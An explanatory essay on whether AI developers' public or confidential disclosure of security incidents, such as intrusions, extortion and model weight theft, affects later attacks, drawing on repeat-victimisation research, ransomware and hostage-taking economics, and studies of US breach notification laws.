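# Incident disclosure by AI developers and its effects on later attacks against them

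## Incidents, disclosures and later attacks: what has to be measured

Incident disclosure means telling people outside an organisation that its security has failed. Banks, hospitals and retailers have done it for years, often because breach notification laws required them to tell the people whose data had leaked. AI developers now face the same decision, and they hold things that criminals and foreign governments want. A public account of one break-in might encourage other attackers, or it might make the next break-in less likely, for instance if the publicity forces repairs. No study seems to have measured which of these happens to AI developers. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of organisation, and it is easy to misread without knowing what needs to be compared.

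Suppose an AI developer's security staff discover that an outsider has been using an engineer's account for two weeks. The intruder has read internal messages and copied some files, but the staff can't yet tell which ones. The company could close the account and say nothing. It could choose confidential reporting, which means telling a regulator, the police, affected customers or other AI companies, but not the public. Or it could choose public disclosure, which tells everyone, including potential attackers. If somebody breaks in again eight months later, the question is whether the company's earlier choice affected the chance of that second attack.

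### Types of incident

An incident is a breach of an organisation's security. In an intrusion, someone enters the organisation's systems without permission. In an extortion attack, someone demands money, typically for unlocking systems or keeping stolen data private. In an insider leak, a person with legitimate access passes information out, on purpose or through carelessness. The theft of model weights is the incident most specific to AI developers. These categories often overlap, since an intruder who copies files may then demand money for them.

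Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of making weights with the cost of using stolen ones. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The thief also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

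A developer cannot recall stolen model weights. A company can cancel a stolen password, but weights are a file that the thief can copy and run on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when developers publish weights on purpose, anyone can download, modify and run them, and the developer cannot recall them. A thief who posts stolen weights online creates the same situation. If the thief keeps them private, the developer is somewhat better off but cannot check that every copy has gone. By 2024, RAND had counted one permanent leak of a model that was then among the best in the world, and possibly a second.

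Insider leaks are harder to identify because the leaked material may be an idea. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, with the know-how behind them, which is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. The experts they consulted thought that human routes to this know-how, such as recruiting a source or listening to a careless employee, were highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. Such a leak may leave no trace, so the company may have nothing to disclose.

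The type of incident also affects what counts as a "later attack". After an intrusion, it is usually another intrusion, by the same people or by others. After extortion, it may be re-extortion, a further demand for money after a payment, which needs no new break-in because the attacker still has the data. After a theft of weights, the thief has little reason to come back for the same model, though other thieves may want it and the first may return for its successor. A single count of "repeat attacks" would mix these different events.

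### Types of disclosure

"Disclosure" covers a similar range of behaviour. Disclosures differ most obviously in their audience, which the company can't always control. Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) that Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, told affected customers about two breaches in October 2026 and published a notice. Notion, one of those customers, then published its own. A confidential report to many customers can become public in the same way, even if the company doesn't want it to.

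The delay between a breach and its disclosure varies widely. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit that has tracked breach notices since 2005, examined the notices that US state and federal agencies released in 2025. Among notices that gave the dates of both the breach and the report, the most common delay was 91 to 180 days. Such delays complicate studies of repeat attacks. If a company is attacked again in the third month and discloses the first breach in the fifth, the disclosure can't have caused the second attack, but a study that counts every repeat within a year of the first breach would include it.

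Notices also vary in detail, from saying only that an incident occurred to explaining how the attacker got in. Among the 2025 notification letters that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could obtain, only 17% named a specific method of attack. If studies of these notices find no effect on later attacks, that would mainly be evidence about vague announcements, and much weaker evidence about technical reports that another attacker could learn from.

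A journalist, a security researcher, a customer or the attacker may reveal an incident before the company does. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how customers and card companies exposed the breach at the retailer Target before Target confirmed it. At LinkedIn, the hackers published stolen encrypted passwords, hoping that other hackers would help crack them, and LinkedIn acknowledged the breach afterwards. In a case like that, other attackers already have the news and some of the data, so the company's statement adds little to what they know. It seems wrong to group it with incidents that would have stayed secret if the company had said nothing.

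### Attempted, successful and recorded attacks

An attempted attack is any effort to break in, a successful attack is one that works, and a publicly recorded attack is one that researchers can find a record of. Disclosure could raise the number of one kind while lowering another. Suppose a company normally faces ten serious attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, so it expects one successful attack. After it discloses an incident, attempts rise to fifteen, but repairs made at the same time cut the chance of success to 5%, so it now expects 0.75 successful attacks a year. Whether disclosure "increased attacks" therefore depends on whether one counts attempts or successes.

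Most studies cannot count all incidents or all later attacks. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey of organisations by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives some idea of how many go unreported. In it, 43% of businesses said they had experienced a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. That figure includes unsuccessful attempts, and most of it is phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to trick staff. Only 19% of businesses had suffered something that met the legal definition of a cyber crime, and only 3% had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing. Of the businesses with a breach or attack, only 40% told anyone outside the organisation about the most disruptive one. Often they told a bank or an internet provider, which creates no public record. The survey also misses incidents that businesses did not notice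 or chose not to mention.

Publicly known attacks aren't a random sample of all attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that US listed companies disclosed themselves, between 2010 and 2015, with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company's own disclosure and by 3.56% in the month after an outsider's discovery. The researchers took the gap as a sign that companies hide their more severe attacks, and two other measures of severity supported this interpretation. Share prices alone can't rule out that some of the gap might come from investors punishing the concealment. The comparison also leaves out withheld attacks that nobody uncovered.

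In research on repeat attacks, this selection applies twice, because a first attack has to become public to enter the data and a second has to become public to count as a repeat. Suppose two companies each suffer two attacks, and one discloses 90% of its incidents while the other discloses 30%. If the first attack is public, the second has a 90% chance of appearing in the data at the more open company and a 30% chance at the other. The more open company therefore looks three times as prone to repeat attacks, although both were attacked equally often.

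### The comparison that would answer the question

The ideal comparison is between the same organisation, attacked in the same way, with and without disclosure. Let *A*₁ be the number of later attacks the developer would suffer in the next year if it disclosed, and *A*₀ the number if it stayed silent. The effect of disclosure is *A*₁ − *A*₀. A real company either discloses or stays silent, so nobody can observe the difference directly.

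With many companies, one could estimate the average difference disclosure makes to later attacks by tossing a coin after each breach to decide whether the company discloses it. The two groups would then be alike, on average, in everything else, including size, defences and the severity of the first attack. Later attacks would have to be counted the same way in both groups, ideally from internal logs, because public announcements would miss attacks that secretive companies don't report. Measuring the effect of confidential reporting would require a third group.

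Companies probably wouldn't agree to let a coin toss decide whether they disclose an incident. Researchers can instead look for situations that resemble the coin toss, such as a new law that forces disclosure in one place before another, or follow breached companies and try to adjust for the differences between them. How far to trust the results depends mostly on how well the study accounts for one rival explanation.

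### Prior difference in risk and event dependence

Organisations that have suffered one attack are more likely than others to suffer another. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), a study of a large database of cyber losses, found that over 60% of the companies with recorded losses had suffered more than one attack between 2008 and 2020.

DSIT found that UK businesses that were victims of cyber crime experienced a median of three crimes in a year and a mean of 19, which implies that a few businesses suffer a very large number of crimes. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has recorded 44 separate breaches at the three big American credit bureaus since 2009.

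Criminologists observed this pattern long before computer crime became common, and they have two explanations for it. Pease (1998), in *Repeat Victimisation*, a review for the British Home Office, calls them "flag" and "boost". The flag account attributes repeat crimes to a prior difference in risk. The first crime only marks out a target that was already attractive or easy, like an expensive house with poor locks, and the same features lead to the second crime. In the boost account, which is event dependence, the first crime itself changes the chance of the next, for example because the burglar has learned the layout or couldn't carry everything away. *Repeat Personal Victimization* (Tseloni and Pease, 2003) describes the two causes as intertwined, and both can operate on the same target.

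Pease gives the example of a sports team that loses its first two matches. The team may have been poor both times, or the first defeat may have destroyed its confidence. The results look the same, but a coach would want new players in one case and a boost to morale in the other. An AI developer that is attacked twice is in a similar position. Keeping quiet about the first attack might help if attackers come because they read about it, but not if they return because the developer's defences are weak.

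Differences in risk that exist before any attack can by themselves produce a high rate of repeat attacks. In an invented example with 10,000 firms, 9,000 each have a 2% risk of a successful attack every year, and the other 1,000 each have a 20% risk. Neither past events nor disclosures change these risks.

| | Low-risk firms | High-risk firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
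| Yearly risk | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Victims in year one | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| Expected to be victims again in year two | 3.6 | 40 | 43.6 |

The overall rate is 3.8%. But high-risk firms, a tenth of the population, make up more than half of the first year's victims, so an expected 43.6 of those 380 victims, or about 11.5%, are attacked again in the second year. The rate for firms not attacked in the first year is about 3.5%. Neither an attack nor the news of it changes a firm's risk in this example, though someone who saw only these two rates might conclude that the risk more than triples.

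Comparing only firms that have already suffered an attack doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 80% of the high-risk victims disclose, perhaps because they are large and closely regulated, and only 30% of the low-risk ones do. Even if disclosure has no effect, the firms that disclosed then face a risk of about 15.5% in the second year, compared with about 6.3% for the silent ones. The bias could equally run the other way. Amir, Levi and Livne found weaker corporate governance at companies that withheld attacks. If weak governance goes with weak security, the silent firms would be at higher risk, and disclosure would appear to protect firms when it doesn't.

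Event dependence may still be important. Pease thought it was probably the main source of repeat crime. Much of the case for that rests on interviews with offenders, who said they went back because the first crime had been easy or because the victim had replaced the stolen goods. Pease also stressed that victims can offset this increased risk by changing something after the crime. Of businesses that had a breach or attack, 61% told DSIT that they had acted to prevent another. A study of what happens after disclosure will therefore also pick up the effect of these changes, and would need to work out which of them the company would have made even without disclosing the incident.

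Measuring event dependence also requires separating the effect of the attack from the effect of the news about it. In early results on solved burglaries that Pease reports, the same person committed the repeat in about 80% of cases. Returning burglars and hackers already know about the target without a public announcement. In one set of interviews with burglars who had gone back to a house, however, almost half said they went because other offenders had told them about a home those offenders had burgled. This is the closest the burglary research comes to an effect of disclosure, though the offenders shared the information privately and probably included more practical detail than most companies put in a breach notice.

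## Why disclosure might attract attackers or deter them

A company's public account of a hack can show attackers how hard the company is to attack and what they could gain, but it can also give them reasons to stay away. Extortion is the simplest case to analyse because the attacker wants money, so the gains and costs are in the same units.

### The extortionist's calculation

Let *p* be the chance that an attempted attack gets in, *q* the chance that the victim then pays, *R* the payment and *c* the cost of the attempt. An average attempt brings in *p* × *q* × *R*, so a profit-seeking attacker goes ahead if

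*p* × *q* × *R* > *c*.

Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, use a fuller version of this, in which an attacker divides effort between two groups of organisations, such as hospitals and universities. The attacker's profit is the expected number of victims who pay, times the ransom, minus the cost of the effort and the fixed cost of developing the ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). A rational attacker does not attack if these costs exceed the expected ransom income.

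The table below applies the simple version to an AI developer, with invented figures.

| What attackers believe about the company | *p* | *q* | *R* | *c* | Expected gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 25% | $2 million | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| It refuses to pay | 10% | 5% | $2 million | $30,000 | −$20,000 |
| It refuses to pay but has an unrepaired weakness | 30% | 5% | $2 million | $30,000 | $0 |
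| It has improved its defences | 5% | 25% | $2 million | $30,000 | −$5,000 |
| An attack would hurt it more than they had thought | 10% | 25% | $3 million | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| An attack on it would bring in the police | 10% | 25% | $2 million | $50,000 | $0 |

Initially, an attempt brings in $50,000 on average and costs $30,000. Suppose the company discloses an incident and says that it refused to pay. If attackers believe this, *q* falls to 5% and the expected gain of $20,000 becomes a $20,000 loss. But if the disclosure also exposes a weakness that the company hasn't repaired, *p* might rise to 30%, and the attacker would break even. At 50%, the expected gain would return to $20,000, cancelling the deterrent effect of the refusal. The company should worry well before that point, because any attacker who tries at 30% is three times as likely to get in as before.

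The result also depends heavily on *c*. If an attempt costs $5,000 instead of $30,000, attacking the company that refuses to pay still yields an average profit of $5,000.

Real criminals may not do this arithmetic. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019) argue in *To pay or not* that they will drift towards the profitable strategies anyway, because they earn more as they get closer to them. A more serious limitation is that attackers with limited time also compare targets. A company that offers a small expected profit may be safe while others offer a larger one, and a disclosure that makes one company less attractive may send attackers to other companies.

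### What a disclosure tells attackers

A disclosure can raise *p* if it comes out before the repairs are finished. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives a listed company four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. According to HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, a common criticism of such deadlines is that they make companies reveal weaknesses before they can fix them, which may attract further attacks and gives companies a reason to manipulate or delay what they report. Most breach notices do not name the method of attack, so the risk probably comes mainly from unusually detailed or early notices.

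Repairs lower *p*, but they may have to lower it a long way to deter attacks. In the example, with *q* at 25%, an attack stops being profitable only when *p* falls below 6%, so the defences have to stop 94% of attempts. Cartwright and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a model in which the victim chooses how much to spend on defence. When a failed attempt costs the criminal very little, as with mass emails, only near-perfect defences deter attacks. Weaker defences are enough for a company that rarely pays. With *q* at 5%, stopping 70% of attempts removes the profit, so repairs and a reputation for refusing to pay reinforce each other.

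News of a payment can raise *q*, because it shows that the company is willing to pay. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* models several firms facing attacks over several periods, where each payment encourages more attacks on both the firm that paid and the others. According to *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), attackers need a reputation for restoring files after payment, because a rational victim pays only if there is a good chance of getting the files back. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that ransomware may be the only cybercrime that benefits from being well known, and they cite an FBI agent who said in 2015 that the bureau often advised victims to pay. The huge publicity around the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 instead spread the message that paying was pointless. A company that discloses that it paid and got nothing back might therefore make itself look like an easy target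 while making other victims less willing to pay.

The payment *R* depends on what the victim stands to lose. Another model by Cartwright and colleagues gives the best opening demand for a criminal who might destroy the files if the victim's offer is too low. If the chance of arrest is negligible and a victim who offers nothing has a 50% chance of losing the files, the best demand is a third of what the files are worth to the victim, or $2 million for files worth $6 million. Criminals usually have to guess this value, and a company that publishes what an incident cost it makes the guess easier. *Ransomware Negotiation* adds that a ransom cannot exceed what the victim is able to pay, which for a listed company is already partly public.

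There is some evidence that firms that reveal they own something valuable are attacked more often. *Snatched secrets* (Basuchoudhary and Searle, 2019) cites a finding by Ettredge and colleagues that firms which mention their trade secrets in financial filings are more likely to be breached later. These firms may already have been at higher risk, since valuable secrets would attract thieves whether or not the firms mentioned them. For a leading AI developer, the effect is probably small because everyone already knows that it owns something valuable.

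Disclosure can also raise *c*, if the risk of arrest counts as a cost. An attacker who would pay $1 million to avoid prison, and who thinks police involvement makes prison two percentage points more likely, faces an extra cost of $20,000 (the last row of the table). Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reviews four decades of work on hostage-taking and concludes that what happens to the kidnappers appears to matter most, with kidnappings declining where the authorities catch them and destroy their gangs. Cartwright and colleagues think the chance of punishment for ransomware is very low, so a report to the police may add little to *c* at present.

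Disclosure warns other possible victims. Laszka and colleagues assume that each additional organisation is harder for an attacker to compromise, partly because organisations hear about a widespread attack and take precautions. Most of this benefit goes to companies other than the one that disclosed.

Many of these effects don't require public disclosure. A company can repair its systems without telling anyone, and it can inform the police and warn other AI developers in confidence. But a reputation for refusing to pay deters attackers only if they hear about the refusal. Publicity may also force repairs that managers would otherwise postpone. Unlike confidential reporting, however, public disclosure tells strangers about weaknesses, losses and past payments, so it is the better choice only if the benefits of reputation and pressure outweigh the harm from releasing that information.

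### Theft of model weights

A thief who wants to run, study or sell a model does not need the developer to pay anything. If *V* is what the weights are worth to the thief, the condition becomes

*p* × *V* > *c*.

The chance that the victim pays, *q*, doesn't affect the expected gain from stealing weights, so a public refusal to pay doesn't deter the thief. Suppose that the weights are worth $5 million to a thief, an attempt costs $60,000 and the chance of success is 2% (these figures are also invented). The expected gain is $40,000 whatever the developer has said about ransoms. If repairs cut the chance of success to 1%, the thief expects to lose $10,000. For a government that wants the model for military purposes, the value of the weights, *V*, might be so large that even a very small chance of success justifies the cost. Repairs would then reduce successful thefts without stopping the attempts.

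Some attackers will both demand money and sell what they took. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* finds that keeping backups and never paying may make ordinary ransomware unprofitable but may not work against attackers who can sell the data. In the earlier example, an attacker who believed the victim would refuse to pay had an expected loss of $20,000 per attempt. If the attacker can also sell the stolen files for $500,000, whether or not the victim pays, a successful attack is worth an average of $600,000 instead of $100,000, and each attempt has an expected profit of $30,000.

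A completed theft reduces *V* to almost nothing for the thief who has the weights, and for everyone else too if that thief posts them online. A newer model restores the incentive, but less for the original thief than for a rival. Suppose the developer's next model is worth $8 million to a thief who has nothing, and the stolen copy of the old one is still worth $3 million to the thief who has it. The original thief gains $5 million by upgrading, the same amount the first theft was worth, while a rival gains the full $8 million. But the original thief may have other advantages, such as knowing the developer's network or having kept a way in. This is event dependence that doesn't depend on publicity, and only repairs would reduce it.

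Publicity mostly adds information for rivals, who learn that the theft is possible. This matters most if they had assumed that the developer's defences were too strong to be worth testing. Public confirmation may also help the thief sell the stolen weights, since a buyer would otherwise have trouble knowing whether they are genuine. But it could also alert honest buyers and make the weights harder to use openly. It's hard to say which effect on *V* would be larger. Neither would matter to a government that keeps the weights for itself.

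### When companies would rather stay silent

Even if confidential reporting has most of the benefits and few of the dangers, companies might still avoid it. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) shows why, using a model in which two identical firms each decide how much to spend on security and whether to report breaches to an authority. A breach at one firm can spread to the other. The authority uses the reports to advise firms on how to stop attacks spreading, so a report protects the other firm but not the one that makes it. Reporting also has a cost, *D*, which includes paperwork and any damage to the firm if the authority publishes the news.

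Without enforcement, a firm that reports pays *D* and gets nothing in return, so it stays silent. Suppose that the authority audits firms at random, with probability *A*, and fines any firm with an unreported breach an amount *S*. If an audit finds the breach, the firm pays the fine and bears the cost of disclosure as well. Silence therefore costs *A* × (*D* + *S*) on average, and the firm prefers to report once

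*A* ≥ *D* / (*D* + *S*).

If the fine for hiding a breach equals the cost of disclosing it, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme note that Germany had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering all of them would need over 40,000 audits. Larger fines would reduce that number, but auditors cannot tell a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both would pay the larger fines. In their model, such a law lowers total costs only if breaches spread easily, reporting costs little, the authority gives effective advice and firms detect most of their breaches. They add that no empirical evidence supported the optimistic assumptions about the authority.

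In this model, the chance of an attack doesn't depend on who has disclosed what, so the model cannot show whether disclosure attracts attackers. But *D* can include managers' fear that it does. With a disclosure cost of $200,000 and a fine of $1 million, firms report if the chance of an audit is at least 17%. If managers also expect, rightly or wrongly, that disclosure will bring $300,000 in losses from new attacks, the chance of an audit must be at least 33%.

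Compulsory reporting can also change what companies spend money on. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme find that firms required to report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them, although the way the authority enforces the law can shift spending back towards prevention. A company that responded in this way would find and report more incidents without becoming any harder to attack.

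Companies can also share information directly with each other. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each player does better by not cooperating. For example, ten AI developers might each gain $20,000 from every other developer that shares and lose $100,000 by sharing their own information. If all ten share, each ends up $80,000 ahead. But a developer that stays silent while the other nine share ends up $180,000 ahead, and one that shares alone loses $100,000. Each developer is $100,000 better off staying silent whatever the others do, so nobody shares.

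This can change if the companies deal with each other for years and care enough about the future, because each can then make its cooperation depend on how the others have behaved. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sharing can then continue even if nobody can check perfectly whether a company's reports are complete. The companies need either an outside body that rates the reports or a way to tell each other which members they suspect of holding back. However, the model treats each company's security spending as fixed, so better sharing cannot change it.

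Older models give different results for that effect. According to Laube and Böhme's review, Gordon and colleagues found that sharing can replace a firm's own security spending, while Gal-Or and Ghose found that the two can increase together. Hausken added an attacker who responds to what firms do. In that model, firms share more when their security is more interdependent, and share nothing when there is no interdependence. By this reasoning, AI developers that rely on the same suppliers would have some reason to share.

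Basuchoudhary and Searle's model is the closest to the theft of weights, because it concerns a firm that has lost trade secrets in a breach. The firm has either high or low security, and the FBI must decide how much priority to give any report the firm makes without knowing which level of security it has. If every breach becomes public anyway, both kinds of firm report, and the FBI gives their reports high priority only if it thinks enough firms have high security. If unreported breaches stay secret, only high-security firms report, and the FBI gives all reports high priority.

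Basuchoudhary and Searle conclude that firms are more likely to invest in high security if they can keep breaches private. Part of their reasoning is that hackers would target the low-security firms that stay silent, which would push those firms to improve. But the model holds the supply of crime fixed, so this prediction isn't derived from it. The prediction also seems doubtful, because if breaches stay secret, a hacker can't distinguish a firm that hid one from a firm that never had one. Their results also depend on assumed preferences, for example that when a breach can be kept secret, a high-security firm would rather stay silent than report it and receive low priority.

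The paper also describes a longer-term danger of not reporting, based on work by Lagazio and colleagues. If victims rarely report crimes, the government underestimates how much crime there is and polices it less effectively, so crime grows. This is a weak reason for a single company to report, since its own report makes little difference to policing as a whole.

### Promises not to pay

A company that announces it will never pay a ransom is trying to lower *q*. Attackers have good reason to doubt the promise, because a company can make it for free but could lose a lot of money by keeping it. Suppose that losing its files would cost the company $5 million and the attacker wants $2 million. After an attack, paying would save the company $3 million. Cartwright and colleagues call a threat to refuse in this situation "non-credible", and an attacker who knows the figures would ignore it.

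A footnote makes an exception for governments and firms that may face repeated attacks, since refusing to pay could build a reputation that deters later ones. In the example, refusing costs $3 million now. If the reputation saves the company $1 million a year, it takes three years to recover that cost, so a company short of money, or a chief executive about to leave, might still pay. Leading AI developers can expect repeated attacks and should have more to gain from such a reputation than a small business.

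The theory behind this comes from research on hostage-taking. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to not negotiating. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) lists what their argument requires: the kidnappers must believe the pledge, everyone must have all the relevant information, the kidnappers must gain nothing unless negotiation succeeds, and the government must spend enough on protection to stop kidnappers from taking hostages. It calls each condition suspect in practice. The pledge is also "time inconsistent", meaning a government that made it sincerely would want to break it if the hostages were valuable enough.

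A victim's promise not to pay a ransom may be most convincing when the victim has little reason to pay. In Laszka and colleagues' model, the highest ransom a victim will pay is its loss from the attack divided by its backup effort, so doubling the effort halves that maximum. Backups don't help when data is stolen, but in that case the attacker can offer only a promise to delete the copies. Cartwright and colleagues show that a victim who expects the attacker to take the money and break the deal has no reason to pay. An AI developer could never confirm that stolen weights had been deleted, so its promise not to pay for deletion should be fairly easy to believe. That promise would discourage ransom demands for weights, but not thefts by people who want to use them.

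A law could also remove the company's choice about whether to pay. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* finds that taxes or subsidies could be enough to discourage payments if attackers do not adapt to them, but that a ban may be the only remedy if they do. Even a ban would lower *q* only to the extent that attackers expected victims to obey it.

Evidence from kidnappings suggests that payments influence later kidnappings more than negotiating policies do. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that successful negotiations by kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. RAND's research in the early 1970s, which Jenkins worked on, found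 little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and further kidnappings. The studies used different methods and covered different periods, but their findings are compatible if kidnappers respond more to what governments do than to what they announce. Jenkins also suggests that an announced policy may fail because kidnappers don't know about it, don't believe it, or want something other than a ransom, such as publicity.

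Refusing to pay ransoms can put hostages' lives at risk, and governments do not always keep to such a policy. France tried to become tougher on kidnappers in 2010 but still paid the Islamic State in 2014. According to New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, 12 of the 16 deaths of French hostages in its database came after a failed rescue attempt in 2010. Some of those deaths resulted from rescue attempts or from reprisals for them, so not all of them can be attributed to refusing ransoms.

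A company that promises not to pay attackers and then secretly pays can end up worse off, if the payment becomes known, than if it had never promised. In the 1980s, extremists in Lebanon freed Father Martin Jenco, a Catholic aid official, after holding him for 18 months. It later emerged that the United States had secretly sold arms to Iran, against its own policy, to get Iran's help in freeing Jenco and other hostages. Jenkins says this helped blur perceptions of American policy. Governments can also be suspected of paying when they did not. In the cases RAND studied, terrorists elsewhere sometimes believed that a genuine rescue was a cover story for a ransom.

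In the opening example, *q* fell from 25% to 5% when attackers believed the company's refusal to pay. If a secret payment then comes out, attackers may conclude that the company is more willing to pay than they had thought. If *q* rose to 40%, the expected gain from an attack would be $50,000, compared with $20,000 before the company said anything. The extortionist knows about the payment and may be able to prove it, so a company that pays and publicly denies it gives the extortionist something new to threaten it with.

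## Breach notification laws as natural experiments

Companies that disclose incidents by choice may differ in many ways from companies that stay silent. A law that requires disclosure removes much of that choice, though some companies will break it. US states adopted breach notification laws at different times, so researchers can compare companies that had to disclose with companies in states that did not yet require it.

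California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every other state and the District of Columbia had one. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) lists all 51. Many of the laws require notice to the state's attorney general as well as to the people affected.

Luck seems to have played a part in when states adopted breach notification laws, though the timing was not fully random. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) was an early national study of these laws. In an earlier version, Romanosky and colleagues quote Joe Simitian, a legislator behind California's law, who credited its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures". They also checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner,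 and found no such pattern.

### Difference-in-differences

Researchers usually study such laws with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change in a group not yet affected. Suppose state A adopts a law and state B does not. The table gives invented numbers of breaches per 1,000 firms, first counting every breach and then only those that reach a public database.

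| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, all breaches | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| State B, all breaches | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| State A, recorded breaches | 50 | 88 | +38 |
| State B, recorded breaches | 40 | 60 | +20 |

Breaches rose from 100 to 110 in state A, which had the law, and by 40 in state B, which did not. If state A would have had the same increase without the law, it would have reached 140 breaches. The estimated effect of the law is therefore 10 − 40 = −30, or about 21% below the expected 140. State A's figures alone would suggest that the law had failed.

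This depends on the "parallel trends" assumption, that the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe how state A would have changed without its law, but researchers can check whether the two states changed by similar amounts in the years before it. The states can start at different levels, because a permanent difference, such as state A having more banks, cancels out when researchers compare each state with its own past.

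The estimate from recorded breaches has the opposite sign. In this example, half of all breaches normally become public, but the law raises the share in state A to 80%. The estimated effect is now 38 − 20 = +18, so a law that prevented breaches appears to have caused them. Romanosky and colleagues considered this problem serious enough to avoid using breach counts entirely.

With 51 jurisdictions and many years, researchers usually fit an equation such as

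*Y*ⱼₜ = *β* × *L*ⱼₜ + *s*ⱼ + *y*ₜ + error.

Here *Y* is the number of breaches in state *j* in year *t*, and *L* is 1 if the state has a law that year and 0 if it doesn't. The term *s* accounts for lasting differences between states, *y* accounts for changes common to all states in a given year, and *β* is the effect of the law.

### Effects on breaches

*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024, *MIS Quarterly*) reports the most encouraging result. It used difference-in-differences on individual US firms and found that breaches fell after the laws took effect. The reduction was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, but not necessarily large. It covered both outside cyberattacks and breaches that originated within the firm.

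The effect was stronger at firms that relied more on sensitive customer data, operated where privacy protection was stricter, or held more intangible and digital assets. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely than others to appoint executives who specialised in IT and to fix weaknesses in their IT-related internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its systems and records reliable. Kim and colleagues suggest that these changes may help explain the fall in breaches. This is plausible, but a firm can appoint an IT executive and have fewer breaches without one causing the other.

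Vaaler and Greenwood, by contrast, found no significant change in the number of breaches or records exposed after states adopted notification laws. They used Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database to count breaches in each state from 2005 to 2019, which gave them 765 state-years. They also found no significant change when they looked only at outside hacks, or only at laws that let individuals sue.

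Vaaler and Greenwood describe these results as "precisely estimated nulls", but the estimates for breach counts don't seem very precise. The central estimate is a fall of about 4%, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. For outside hacks, the interval runs from a fall of 26% to a rise of 35%. They call the result precise partly because they treat a difference of less than 6.75 breaches per state per year as negligible. A law that prevented a tenth of all breaches would be useful, but this study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

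Better reporting could also have hidden a real fall in breaches, as in the table. During Vaaler and Greenwood's study, 14 states began publishing breach notices, which made breaches there easier to find. To check whether this affected their results, they repeated the analysis without incidents from state attorneys general, and separately for healthcare breaches, which come largely from federal sources. The results were still statistically insignificant. This makes it less likely that better reporting hid a fall, but doesn't rule it out, because the press can also learn of a breach from a letter sent to thousands of customers.

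It is also hard to tell which firms a law affects. These laws apply based on where customers live, so a retailer in Oregon had to notify its Californian customers even before Oregon had a law. But the database may assign a breach to the state where the company is based. Some of the firms counted as unaffected were therefore already under pressure to improve, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

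Another problem is that states adopted their laws at different times, so the method partly compares late adopters with states that already have a law. If the early adopters are still improving their security, a late state's law can look useless even if it works. In Vaaler and Greenwood's analysis of the number of records exposed, these comparisons made up about 85% of the weight. The other 15% came from comparisons with states that did not yet have a law, which showed a large fall in records exposed. But a newer method, designed to weight the comparisons properly, showed no clear fall, so the timing problem is only a reason for caution about the null result.

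The two studies may not contradict each other, since a modest reduction at the firms that Kim and colleagues studied would fit within Vaaler and Greenwood's wide intervals. Neither study offers much support for the fear that compulsory disclosure leads to a surge in attacks, although Vaaler and Greenwood's intervals would also allow for an increase of up to a fifth in recorded breaches.

### Effects on identity theft

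Romanosky and colleagues avoided the problem with breach counts by studying identity theft, which victims report to the US Federal Trade Commission whether or not a company discloses a breach. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009.

Smaller estimates from earlier versions still circulate. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Schneier reported an estimate of 2%, based on data up to 2007. A later draft of the study extended the data to 2009 and estimated 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. The extra years mattered because many states adopted their laws late in the period.

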